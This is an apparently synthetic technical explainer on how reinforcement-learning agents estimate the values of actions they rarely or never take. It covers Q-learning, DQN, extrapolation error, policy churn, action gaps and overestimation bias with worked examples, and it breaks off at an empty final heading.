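# Learned values of actions an agent rarely or never takes

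## What an action value is and how an action goes untaken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A warehouse robot might observe its position, choose a direction, and receive a reward for each parcel it delivers and a small penalty for each second that passes. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

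Many agents choose actions using learned action values, which estimate how much reward would follow each action in each state. Training corrects these estimates mainly for the actions the agent takes. The estimate for an action it rarely or never takes can be too high or too low, or can depend on how training happened to begin.

### Returns and action values

Such an agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

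The action value, written Q(s,a), is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows a given policy. The average is taken over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. Textbooks call it the "expected" return, a statistical term that does not imply that the agent expects anything in the everyday sense. The true action value depends on the environment and the policy, and the agent has only an estimate of it. The action with the highest estimate in a state is called the greedy action.

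### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known method for learning these estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × ( r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

The target, r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), is a new estimate of the return. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate among all actions a′ available in the next state s′. The error is the target minus the old estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update. If the old estimate is 8, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 10 and γ = 0.9, then the target is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 and the error is 2. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves from 8 to 8.2.

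The reward is the only part of this target that comes from the environment, and the rest is the agent's own estimate. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from single steps without waiting for the whole return, but it also passes errors from each state back to the one before. The maximum is taken over every action in s′, including any that the agent has never taken there, so an untested estimate can enter the target if it is the highest. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates also tends to overstate the value of the best action (maximisation bias).

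*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the update with a small example. An agent moves up or down a corridor of three squares. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each target replaces the old estimate. In the first episode the agent finds the exit by chance, and the estimate for moving down from the lowest square becomes 1. In the second, the estimate for moving down from the middle square becomes 0.9, and in the third, the estimate for moving down from the top square becomes 0.81. The agent never moves up from the lowest square during the first two episodes, so the estimate for that action stays at 0. Its true value, if the agent acts well afterwards, is 0.81, because the detour adds two steps before the same reward.

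The agent would correct that 0 if it tried the move often enough. When Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table, they provably converge to the true values of the best possible policy, provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An action the agent never takes fails the second condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that its estimate will become accurate.

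### One deviation and a different policy

An action value is the value of taking an action a once, whatever the agent's policy would have chosen, and following that policy from the next step on. A policy that takes a every time, or that uses the later options a makes available, can have a very different value.

Suppose an agent faces the same choice in every round, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The agent's policy is always to choose A, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of B under that policy is 9, because the agent misses one reward and then returns to A. The 9 is therefore the value of choosing B once, and a policy of always choosing B would be worth 0.

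The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that fetching a key gives a reward of −1 and opening a door with it on the next step gives a reward of 20, but the agent's policy never opens doors. Fetching the key and then following that policy is worth −1. Fetching it and then opening the door is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The question "What would happen if the agent fetched the key?" therefore has two correct answers, depending on which policy the agent follows afterward.

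Q-learning uses the maximum over next actions in its target, so it estimates the value of taking action a and then always taking the action that the agent estimates to be best. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns values for the policy in use, including its exploratory moves. The two methods can give different values for the same action in the same state and both be correct, because they evaluate different policies.

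### What a value network outputs

A corridor of three squares needs a table of six entries, but a video game has too many possible screens for a table, so agents use a neural network to compute the estimates from the state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, the first such network to learn Atari games from pixels. It takes the last four frames of the game as input and has one output unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network computes all the estimates. Some earlier designs took the action as input along with the state and needed a separate pass for each action.

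A network of this kind outputs a value for every action, including those the agent has never taken, and the output does not show which actions those are. For each remembered step, the DQN loss is the squared difference between the target and the output for the action the agent took. The outputs for the other actions have no error term of their own. Averaged over training, the loss weights each state-action pair by how often the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the data) generates it, so a pair that never occurs has zero weight.

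The network's output for an untaken action can still change. The weights start out random, and because all the outputs share most of them, adjusting them for one action in one state also shifts estimates for other actions and states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls such unplanned changes "churn", which appears after each small batch of training in states that the batch did not contain.

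When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, a network cannot have a separate output for each one. The usual arrangement has two networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates its value, as *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) describes in its background section. A critic that takes the action as an input will return an estimate for any force, including forces far from any in the data.

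### Learning online and offline

An agent that learns online acts while it learns, so its current estimates influence which data it gathers next. An agent that learns offline receives a fixed dataset, such as the logs of human drivers or of an older controller, and cannot try actions itself. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a practical reason for learning offline, which is that unrestricted trial and error is infeasible, expensive or dangerous in most real problems.

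When an agent learning online has too high an estimate for an untaken action, the estimate leads the agent to try the action, and the disappointing result corrects it, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out. Offline, the agent cannot make this correction, so errors at state-action pairs the data do not cover (extrapolation error) can persist and spread. Yet an offline agent cannot simply avoid uncovered actions if it is to improve on the behaviour in its data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the core of the task as answering counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

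### Grades of coverage

Coverage is how often the training data contain a given action in a given state. This report distinguishes four degrees of coverage. An action is common if the data contain it many times in that state, and rare if it appears only occasionally, usually because of random exploration. It is abandoned if the agent tried it and then stopped taking it. It is never tried if the data do not contain it in that state.

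Coverage is a property of a state-action pair. A robot that has turned right at a hundred other junctions may never have done so at this one, and whether that experience improves its estimate here depends on how its network generalises. Coverage also depends on who produced the data. An offline agent may have a well-tested estimate for an action it never takes itself, because the drivers recorded in its training data took it daily.

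Actions can also drop out of the training data over time. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames but learned only from a memory of the most recent million. If it tried an action early and then stopped taking it, that action would eventually disappear from the memory. The network would still have an estimate of the action's value, which later training on other actions could change.

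Agents explore to prevent such gaps. The most common rule, ε-greedy, takes the greedy action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all the actions. Even so, an action can remain untried after many visits to a state. With 18 actions and ε at 1%, a given non-greedy action has a chance of 0.01/18, or 1 in 1,800, of being picked on each visit. The chance that it remains untried after 1,000 visits is (1 − 1/1,800)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 57%, so on average nearly ten of the 17 non-greedy actions would still be untried. The chance that a given one is untried falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits.

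The chance that a given action goes untaken depends heavily on the settings. With four actions instead of 18, it falls from 57% to 8%. With 18 actions and ε = 10%, the level at which Mnih and colleagues held exploration after the first million frames, it is 0.4%. But their agent began with entirely random moves and cut ε from 100% to 10% over those first million frames, so stages of the game that take skill to reach may get little of the heavier early exploration. Other rules explore less evenly. Boltzmann exploration favours actions with higher estimates, so a low estimate directly reduces the chance that the action is taken and the estimate corrected. With two actions estimated at 8 and 2 and a temperature of 1, it takes the second about once in 400 visits.

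The 57% figure also depends on the greedy action staying the same throughout, which it does not do in deep networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied Atari agents, including a DQN variant with 1% random exploration and up to 18 actions, and found that a single training update changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states. These changes varied the agent's behavior enough that, on many games, it still learned well with random exploration switched off. An action can therefore be tried because it briefly becomes the greedy one. But Schaul and colleagues think the greedy action probably switches mostly among actions whose estimates are close to the highest. For an action whose estimate is well below the highest, 57% remains a fair guide.

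### The robot at the junction

A simple example illustrates these grades of coverage. Once per delivery trip, a robot reaches a junction where it can go Left, Middle or Right. After the junction, it follows a fixed policy that is already optimal for each corridor, so deviating once and permanently changing its habit are equivalent here.

| Action | True value | History | Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
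| Left | 10 | the robot's routine choice | about 10 | common |
| Middle | 11 | two trials, both unlucky | 6 | abandoned |
| Right | 2 | no trials | some number | never tried |

Middle is the best corridor on average, but carts sometimes block it. The robot tried Middle twice and has gone Left ever since. The two returns were 5 and 7, so it estimates Middle's value as their average, 6. This estimate is wrong, but anyone with the logs can trace the error to those two attempts.

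Unlike the estimate for Left, the robot's estimate for Right has never been tested by a trip. Right's true value is 2. The robot's steady preference for Left shows only that its estimate for Right is below about 10, since it would go Left whether that estimate were −3, 2 or 9. If the robot had learned offline from a log of other robots' trips and had not yet acted, we wouldn't know even that limit. Suppose an engineer inspects the network and finds that the estimate is 7. What has the engineer learned about the robot?

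## What sets the estimate when training never tests it

The robot has never turned right at this junction, so its estimate of 7 for turning right comes from the values the estimates had before training and from the side effects of training on other actions. The engineer needs to know this to interpret the number.

### The missing error term

Recall that the training loss weights the squared error for each state-action pair by ρ(s,a), that pair's share of the data:

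L = Σ ρ(s,a) × ( target − Q(s,a) )²

Suppose the robot's log for the junction holds 1,000 trips, of which 998 went Left, two went Middle and none went Right. An error of 1 in the estimate for Left adds 0.998 to the loss. An error of 5 for Middle adds 0.002 × 25, or 0.05. An error of any size for Right adds nothing, so reducing the loss does not push that estimate towards the true value.

A designer can give rare pairs more weight, which would make the network fit Middle's two trips more closely. This would not help with Right, which has no trips to reweight. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise note that in offline learning, reweighting the loss can still leave poor estimates if the data lack the actions the new policy would choose.

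### A table keeps the initial value

In a table, each update changes one entry, so the entry for Right keeps the value the programmer gave it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a dataset converges to the optimal values of a second environment, which they construct from the data with the same states and actions. If a state-action pair appears in the data, taking that action in the second environment leads to each next state as often as it did in the data. If the pair doesn't appear, taking the action leads to an extra state that ends the episode, and the reward is the pair's initial estimate.

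If the entry for Right started at 7, the robot learns the correct values for a world in which turning right ends the trip at once with a reward of 7. In that world, Middle yields 5 half the time and 7 the other half, which averages to the robot's estimate of 6. The theorem thus covers both of the robot's errors: the one for Middle, which comes from a small sample, and the one for Right, which comes from having no sample.

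The initial value can also affect estimates for actions in earlier states. Suppose that moving forward from the state one step before the junction earns no reward, and that γ is 0.9. With Right at 7, the highest estimate at the junction is Left's 10, so the estimate for moving forward is 9 and the 7 has no effect on it. With Right at 12, the estimate for moving forward becomes 10.8, although the most the robot could get is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Even if the robot has moved forward from that state a thousand times, its estimate for doing so still depends on the initial value of Right.

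*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) explains why more training does not help. Suppose two tables start with different values and receive the same averaged updates. If the data contain every state-action pair and the learning rate is small enough, each update shrinks the largest difference between the tables, and both reach the true optimal values. But the difference at a pair missing from the data never shrinks. If that pair's action is Right, and one table starts it at 0 and the other at 7, the two values will still be 7 apart after a million updates.

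Action-value estimates almost always start near zero, as Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026). Whether zero is too high or too low depends on the task. The true value of Right is 2, so an estimate left at zero would be slightly too low. If the robot instead received a penalty every second and no other reward, all its true values would be negative, and an action it had never tried would look better than any it had tried.

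### How training on Left moves Right

A network uses the same parameters to estimate the value of every state-action pair, rather than keeping a separate entry for each. The simplest model with shared parameters computes each estimate from a few features of the state and action. Suppose the robot's two features for each corridor are how directly it leads to the destination and how crowded it is. Left has features (1, 0.5) and Right has (0.5, 1). The model's estimate is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights.

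After a trip to the Left, a gradient step changes the weights in proportion to Left's features:

w ← w + η × error × features(Left)

Here η is the step size and the error is the target minus the current estimate for Left. Since the estimate for Right uses the same weights, it changes too:

change in Q(Right) = η × error × overlap

The overlap is the dot product of the two sets of features, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For Left and Right it is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The overlap of Left with itself, which determines how far Left's own estimate moves, is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. So when training raises Left's estimate by 1, it also raises Right's by 1/1.25, or 0.8.

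The robot now learns from a log in which every trip goes Left and returns exactly 10. The table shows two training runs with a step size of 0.1 that differ only in their initial weights.

| | Initial weights (0, 0) | Initial weights (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left before training | 0 | 2.5 |
| Right before training | 0 | 5 |
| Left after one step | 1.25 | 3.44 |
| Right after one step | 1 | 5.75 |
| Final weights | (8, 4) | (6, 8) |
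| Left after training | 10 | 10 |
| Right after training | 8 | 11 |

Both runs fit the data perfectly. Yet the first robot would turn left and the second would turn right, into a corridor worth 2.

With initial weights (w₁, w₂), the final estimate for Right is 8 − 0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂. The 8 comes from training on Left, and the other two terms remain from the initial weights. Initial weights of about (3.3, 0) would give the 7 that the engineer found.

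The calculation is almost the same in a deep network, except that the gradient of a pair's estimate replaces the pair's features. The gradient lists how much the estimate would change if each weight changed slightly. The overlap is the dot product of two such gradients, called the neural tangent kernel. Achiam and colleagues derive the rule from a first-order approximation, so it is exact for the two-weight model but approximate for a deep network, where it can fail if the steps are too large. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* uses the same product of overlap and error to explain churn.

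In deep networks, inputs that look unrelated can have large overlaps. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, study networks that have infinitely wide layers and take the state and action together as input. For inputs of equal length, the overlap then depends only on the angle between them and the number of layers. Two inputs at right angles would have no overlap in a linear model. With one hidden layer, the paper's formula gives an overlap that is 1/(2π), or about 16%, of an input's overlap with itself, and with two hidden layers it gives about 23%. A step that raises one estimate by 1 would raise the other by 0.16 or 0.23, although the two inputs have no feature in common. In networks of ordinary width, the overlap also changes during training, so earlier training affects how far each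 later update spreads.

*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* provides a small measurement of this spread.

This 2020 paper trains an agent to manage a set of queues and tracks its estimate for one action in one state over 200 updates late in training. When the batch contained that state and action together, the estimate moved by an average of +0.071 or −0.098, depending on the sign of the error. When the batch did not contain them, the estimate still typically changed, but by an average of only −0.0003. The agent regularly took this action, so later batches could undo any drift. No batch can undo the drift for an action the agent has never tried, and a steady drift of 0.0003 per update would add up to 3 over 10,000 updates.

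### What "arbitrary" means

The estimate for an untaken action is arbitrary if the data do not determine it. In the example, the only constraint from the data is w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 10. The weights (8, 4) and (6, 8) both satisfy it, and so do (12, −4), which give Right its true value of 2. The weights (12, −4) also make sense, since they reward directness and penalise crowding. But each gradient step moves the weights only in the direction of Left's features, so training from (0, 0) ends at (8, 4). The weight on crowding is positive because the only corridor in the log was somewhat crowded and turned out well.

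The estimate is arbitrary because a different choice of initial weights, which has nothing to do with corridors, would have produced a different number and fitted the log equally well. It is not necessarily random or wrong, since anyone who knows the initial weights and the data can calculate it exactly, and it may happen to be right. It also depends on the data. Training on Left moved Right from 0 to 8 in one run and from 5 to 11 in the other. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the choice and order of training batches also significantly influence a network's final output, even when the overlaps stay fixed.

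Two networks trained on the same data can therefore give similar values for Left but different values for Right. Comparing networks trained with different random seeds is one way to detect an arbitrary estimate.

### When the overlap carries information

Networks are used because they generalise, and evidence from elsewhere can support an estimate for an untaken action well. Suppose the robot has also been down a corridor at another junction, with features (0, 1), and its value was −4. That corridor is as crowded as Right and leads nowhere useful. The weights must now satisfy both w₂ = −4 and w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 10. Only (12, −4) does, so training ends there from any starting point. The estimate for Right is therefore 2 and is no longer arbitrary, even though the robot has still never turned right at this junction.

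The estimate is correct only if the model is correct. The calculation assumes that crowding reduces value by the same amount at both junctions. If Right is crowded with people who step aside for robots, its true value might be 9, but the data would still determine an estimate of 2. Runs from different initial weights would all produce that same wrong estimate.

The overlap is informative if the features that two actions share are the ones that determine their returns. A robot arm that has often pushed with a force of 5.0 newtons probably has a reasonable estimate for 5.1, because the two forces have nearly the same effect. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the error for an absent pair as depending on how much similar data there is. But *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes the kernel as a measure of how similarly the network treats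 two inputs, and inputs that are similar in this sense need not lead to similar rewards.

The values of actions in the same state are often correlated. Most actions have high values when an agent is about to win and low values when it is about to lose. Nagarajan and colleagues give this correlation as a reason to share value between actions. A network can often get the general level of an untaken action's value right from the other actions in the state, but it is harder to learn from them how that action compares with the others.

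### Policy churn

The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues found in Atari agents shows how much these side effects can alter an agent's choices. They compared the network before and after a single update on a sample of states from the agent's memory. Each state scored 1 if the greedy action had changed and 0 if it had not, and the average score was the churn. (For policies that choose at random, the score is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities.)

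On average, each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a DQN variant that uses separate networks to select and evaluate the next action. The average was about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent whose network carries information from one step to the next. Each DoubleDQN update used a batch of 32 remembered steps from a memory of a million, so nearly all the states in which the greedy action changed were outside the batch.

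Churn also continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in each state would change about a million times on average over the 10 million updates of a full DQN training run. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

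The researchers ran several experiments to narrow down the cause of the churn. Most changes were not between actions with identical effects, such as two buttons that do the same thing, even when the agent had three copies of every action. Churn stayed high when the data no longer changed with the policy, which the researchers tested by training agents normally for 50 million frames and then continuing on data from a frozen copy of the policy. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, which rules out the agent's use of its own estimates as the main cause.

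The researchers froze all but the last few layers of the network after 50 million frames, and churn fell substantially as they left fewer layers trainable. It fell most sharply when only the last layer could change. The estimates are then a linear function of fixed features, as in the two-weight example, so an update can still affect other states but cannot change the features. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, exact calculation with a table changed the greedy action in only 9% of states over all of learning. Of the factors the researchers varied in Catch, using function approximation correlated most strongly with churn.

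Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network, in which each update can affect every state and action. In a preliminary comparison that supports this, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and its preferred label for an average image changed only about ten times during training.

These results are strong evidence that training on some pairs changes the relative estimates of others. They are less informative about actions with low estimates, because the measure registers a change only when a different action becomes the highest. If Left stays at 10 while Right drifts from 7 to 9, the churn is zero. Churn also seems to be concentrated in certain states. In R2D2, the policy generally differed from the original only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20, which suggests that the highest-valued action kept switching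 in the same states.

### Small action gaps

A small change in the estimates can switch the greedy action only if the two highest estimates are close together. The difference between them is the action gap. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that a DoubleDQN agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15. The gap was therefore less than 0.3% of the value, and an error of that size in one estimate could reverse the order of the two actions.

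The gaps are small because an action value describes a deviation of only one step, which lasts a fraction of a second in a video game. If the submarine moves left when it should have moved right, it can usually turn back on the next step. With a discount of 0.99, even delaying all future rewards by one step would lower a value of 15 by 0.15, almost four times the average gap.

Schaul and colleagues tested whether small gaps contribute to churn by using Advantage Learning, a method that widens the gaps by lowering the values of actions other than the best. Churn fell substantially. In Catch, they found that churn late in training was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference, and that the greedy action rarely changed in states where a mistake would lose the ball. This helps explain how agents can keep changing their greedy actions and still play well. But the wider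 gap adds no information about the lower action, because the method lowers that action's estimate whether or not the agent has ever tried it.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the dueling network. It splits the last part of the network into one branch that estimates the value of the state, V(s), and another that estimates how much better or worse each action is, A(s,a). The output is

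Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′) over all actions a′

In a dueling network, every update changes V(s), whichever action the agent took, and V(s) is part of the estimate for every action. The design deliberately assumes that actions in the same state have similar values. Updates to an ordinary DQN also move the estimates for other actions, as Nagarajan and colleagues note, but as an uncontrolled side effect of its shared layers. Wang and colleagues say that an update to an ordinary network leaves the other actions' values untouched, which is true of a table but not of a DQN.

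One of their experiments tested this assumption on actions that the agent seldom took. The environment was three connected corridors with 70 states in all, small enough for the researchers to calculate every true value. The behaviour policy took the best action except for a random choice once in 1,000 steps, so with 20 actions it took a given inferior action about once in 20,000 visits to a state. The researchers measured the squared error over all state-action pairs, weighting rare and common actions equally. With five actions, the dueling network and an ordinary one learned at about the same speed. With 10 and 20 actions, the dueling network had lower errors, and its advantage grew with the number of actions. But the added actions all did nothing, so they had identical values and sharing was bound to help. The experiment does not show what happens when an untaken action is very different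 from the rest.

The robot's junction is such a case. Nagarajan and colleagues use a simpler form of value sharing, which adds a multiple of the network's average output to every output. With their default setting and a table instead of a network, an update that raises the estimate for one of three actions by 6 raises each of the others by 5. If all estimates start at 0 and the robot trains only on Left until its estimate reaches 10, the estimate for Right ends at about 8.3. Right's true value is 2, so its estimate would have been closer without sharing, because it would have stayed at 0. With 18 actions, each of the other estimates changes by 20 for every 21 that the taken action's estimate changes.

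Nagarajan and colleagues compared DQN with and without this sharing on 57 Atari games. Because sharing also lowered the values, they divided each action gap by the average value. This relative gap was larger with sharing in a large majority of games. They suggest that the network can use more of its capacity for differences between actions when it doesn't have to learn the common level separately for each one, but they say they have no explanation of the mechanism. They also found that, contrary to the original results, the dueling network did not outperform a DQN with a modern optimiser, so its benefit may depend on older training settings.

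Small gaps between action values also limit what one can learn from an accurate estimate. Suppose a network has never seen a certain action in a Seaquest state worth 15, but estimates its value to within 1% by generalising from the other actions. An error of 1% is 0.15, nearly four times the average gap between the best two actions, so the agent could not tell from the estimate whether the untaken action was better than the one it normally takes.

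## Overestimation from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

When several actions in a state are worth nearly the same, the errors in their estimates largely determine which estimate is highest. The highest estimate therefore tends to be too high. Q-learning uses it as the value of the next state, so its targets can be too high on average even if each action's estimate is right on average.

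Suppose two corridors are both worth 10, and the estimate for each is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. Each estimate averages 10. The higher of the two is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 11, so it averages 10.5.

### The size of the excess

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this excess for any number of actions, assuming that the actions have the same true value and that their errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e.

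To derive their result, rescale each error to y = (error + e)/(2e), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of the n rescaled errors is below y only if all n of them are, which has probability yⁿ. The density of the largest is the derivative of that, n·yⁿ⁻¹, so its average is

∫₀¹ y · n·yⁿ⁻¹ dy = n/(n + 1)

Converting back with error = 2e·y − e gives

average excess = 2e · n/(n + 1) − e = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

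With three actions the excess is 0.5e, and with 18 it is 17/19 of e, or about 0.9e.

The excess is largest when all actions have the same true value. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, its estimate is always the highest and the excess is zero. With two actions and e = 1, a difference of 1 between the true values cuts the excess from 0.33 to 0.04. Thrun and Schwartz expected the excess to be close to its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, and much smaller in games, where few moves are good. Atari games seem closer to navigation, judging by the small action gaps in Seaquest.

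### How bootstrapping compounds the excess

Overestimation in one state raises the targets for the state before it, and taking another maximum adds more. If the estimates in the next state are already too high by b, and the maximum adds c, the new target is too high by γ(b + c). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the figure for three actions with errors of up to 1, the excess is 0.45, then 0.86, then 1.22 as the calculation moves back from the end of the episode. It approaches 4.5, the solution to b = 0.9(b + 0.5). With γ = 0.99, it would approach 49.5. This calculation assumes the worst case at every step and errors that never shrink, so real excesses should usually be smaller.

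An excess that grows with distance from a goal can reverse the agent's choices, whereas an equal excess everywhere would leave them unchanged. Thrun and Schwartz considered an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. Discounting should make its estimates fall with distance from the goal, but if the excess grows faster than the discounted reward shrinks, distant states look better than near ones. With c = 0.5, they expect learning to fail once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), or 0.67. On a 60-step path with five actions per state, they expect it to fail at any discount if the errors can exceed about 0.009, even when every estimate but the first is already correct.

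Their results with a simulated robot, which had five actions and needed to steer around an obstacle, were consistent with this account. Even with the best approximator they tried, the robot completely failed to learn at γ = 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their correct targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1.

### A bound for errors of any kind

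The 1993 calculation needs errors that are independent and evenly spread. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound that needs neither condition. They assume that all m actions in a state have the same true optimal value V, that the errors sum to zero across the actions, and that the mean squared error C is above zero. Then

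max Q(s,a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

For errors of 1, 1 and −2, C is 2 and the bound on the excess is 1, which equals the highest error. The bound applies to every set of estimates that meets the conditions, whereas the earlier formula gives an average. The bound falls as the number of actions grows, even though the typical excess rises, because the excess equals the bound only in the unusual case where one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high.

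The condition that the errors sum to zero does not always hold. If a table of value estimates starts at 0 in a task with large positive rewards, every estimate in a state may be too low, including the highest.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that overestimation can occur without any randomness. They gave ten actions the same true value in each state, then fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few sampled states. Each action's sample lacked a different pair of neighbouring states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sampled point but were less accurate at the missing states, and the overestimation grew. Gaps in coverage are therefore one source of the errors that lead to overestimation when the highest estimate is chosen.

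### Overestimation of well-tried actions

Q-learning can overestimate values even when it updates every action many times. Van Hasselt tested it on roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010), with 170 ways to bet a dollar and one action that leaves the table with no gain or loss. A bet loses about 5 cents on average, and the discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 updates to every action, Q-learning's estimated value for each bet was between $22.63 and $22.67.

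Each bet returns the agent to the same table, so the target for every bet includes the highest of all 171 estimates, and one lucky bet raises the targets for the rest. The learning rate was 1/n for an action's nth update, which makes each estimate the average of all its targets. Inflated early targets therefore lose their influence very slowly. A learning rate that shrank more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60, which is still far from the true value.

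More data reduces the overestimation. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on it in a simpler episodic problem, where the agent chooses among k actions whose rewards have normally distributed noise of size σ. After n episodes, the bound is on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, so four times as many episodes would halve the bound.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, separates choosing the next action from valuing it. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and after each step it does the following:

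1. It picks one table at random to update, say A.
2. It finds the action a* with the highest estimate in the next state according to A.
3. It looks up the value of a* in B, so the target is r + γ·B(s′,a*).
4. It moves A's estimate for the action it has just taken towards that target.

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of value estimates, A and B. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A and uses B's estimate for that action. When it updates B, the tables swap roles. Suppose three actions are all worth 10, and their estimates are 11, 9.5 and 9 in A and 9.8, 10.4 and 9.9 in B. Q-learning with table A alone would use 11, while double Q-learning uses 9.8 to update A. Because the two tables learn from separate experiences, an overestimate in A does not make an overestimate in B more likely.

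Van Hasselt proved that, with independent and unbiased estimates, the value found this way is on average never above the true highest value. The average is below the true highest value if there is any chance of choosing an inferior action. If the corridors are worth 11 and 10, and A ranks the worse one first 30% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 10 = 10.7.

The method removes only errors that the two tables do not share, which limits how much it helps with actions the agent never takes. Such an action keeps its initial value in both tables. If that value is 12 in both and the best action is really worth 11, table A selects the untaken action and table B also values it at 12.

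### Double DQN on Atari

DQN calculates its targets with a target network, a copy of the trained network that the agent refreshes only at intervals. In the original DQN, the target network both selects the next action and supplies its value. In the Double DQN of van Hasselt and colleagues, the trained network selects the action, and the target network still supplies the value.

Double DQN needs no extra network, but its two estimates remain correlated. The target network is an earlier version of the trained network, so both contain any error that has lasted longer than the refresh interval. Immediately after a refresh, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the refresh interval to reduce this effect.

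Their 2015 experiments compared the agents' estimates with the discounted rewards the agents later collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns in the games they plotted. Its median score over the 49 games was 114.7%, against 93.5% for DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. However, DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating, and Double DQN scored half as much as DQN in Centipede.

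### Deep Double Q-learning

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which their agents earned no rewards. They proposed an algorithm closer to the original Double Q-learning. It trains two value functions on different batches of data and uses each to value the actions that the other selects. In the standard version, the two functions are outputs of one network and share all its hidden layers.

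With all 18 actions available in every game, Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47. It made half as many training updates, which might have explained the lower estimates, but it still overestimated less on a subset of 11 games when the researchers doubled the number of updates.

They also varied how much the two value functions shared:

| Shared layers | Estimates | Aggregate score relative to Double DQN |
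|---|---|---|
| all hidden layers | usually the highest of the three | 31% higher |
| only the early, image-processing layers | in between | 32% higher |
| none | often too low | 23% higher |

On the subset of 11 games, they then split the stored experience so that each value function had its own memory. This brought the standard version's average overestimation closer to zero, but its score fell slightly. Two separate networks with separate memories produced even lower estimates and played much worse. Reducing overestimation therefore did not always improve play, perhaps because each network had less data to learn from.

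Even the fully separate networks started with the same random weights, because different starting weights sometimes made training less stable. Two networks that start with the same weights also start with the same errors for every action, and no data directly correct those errors for actions the agent never takes.

### Why positive errors can last longer

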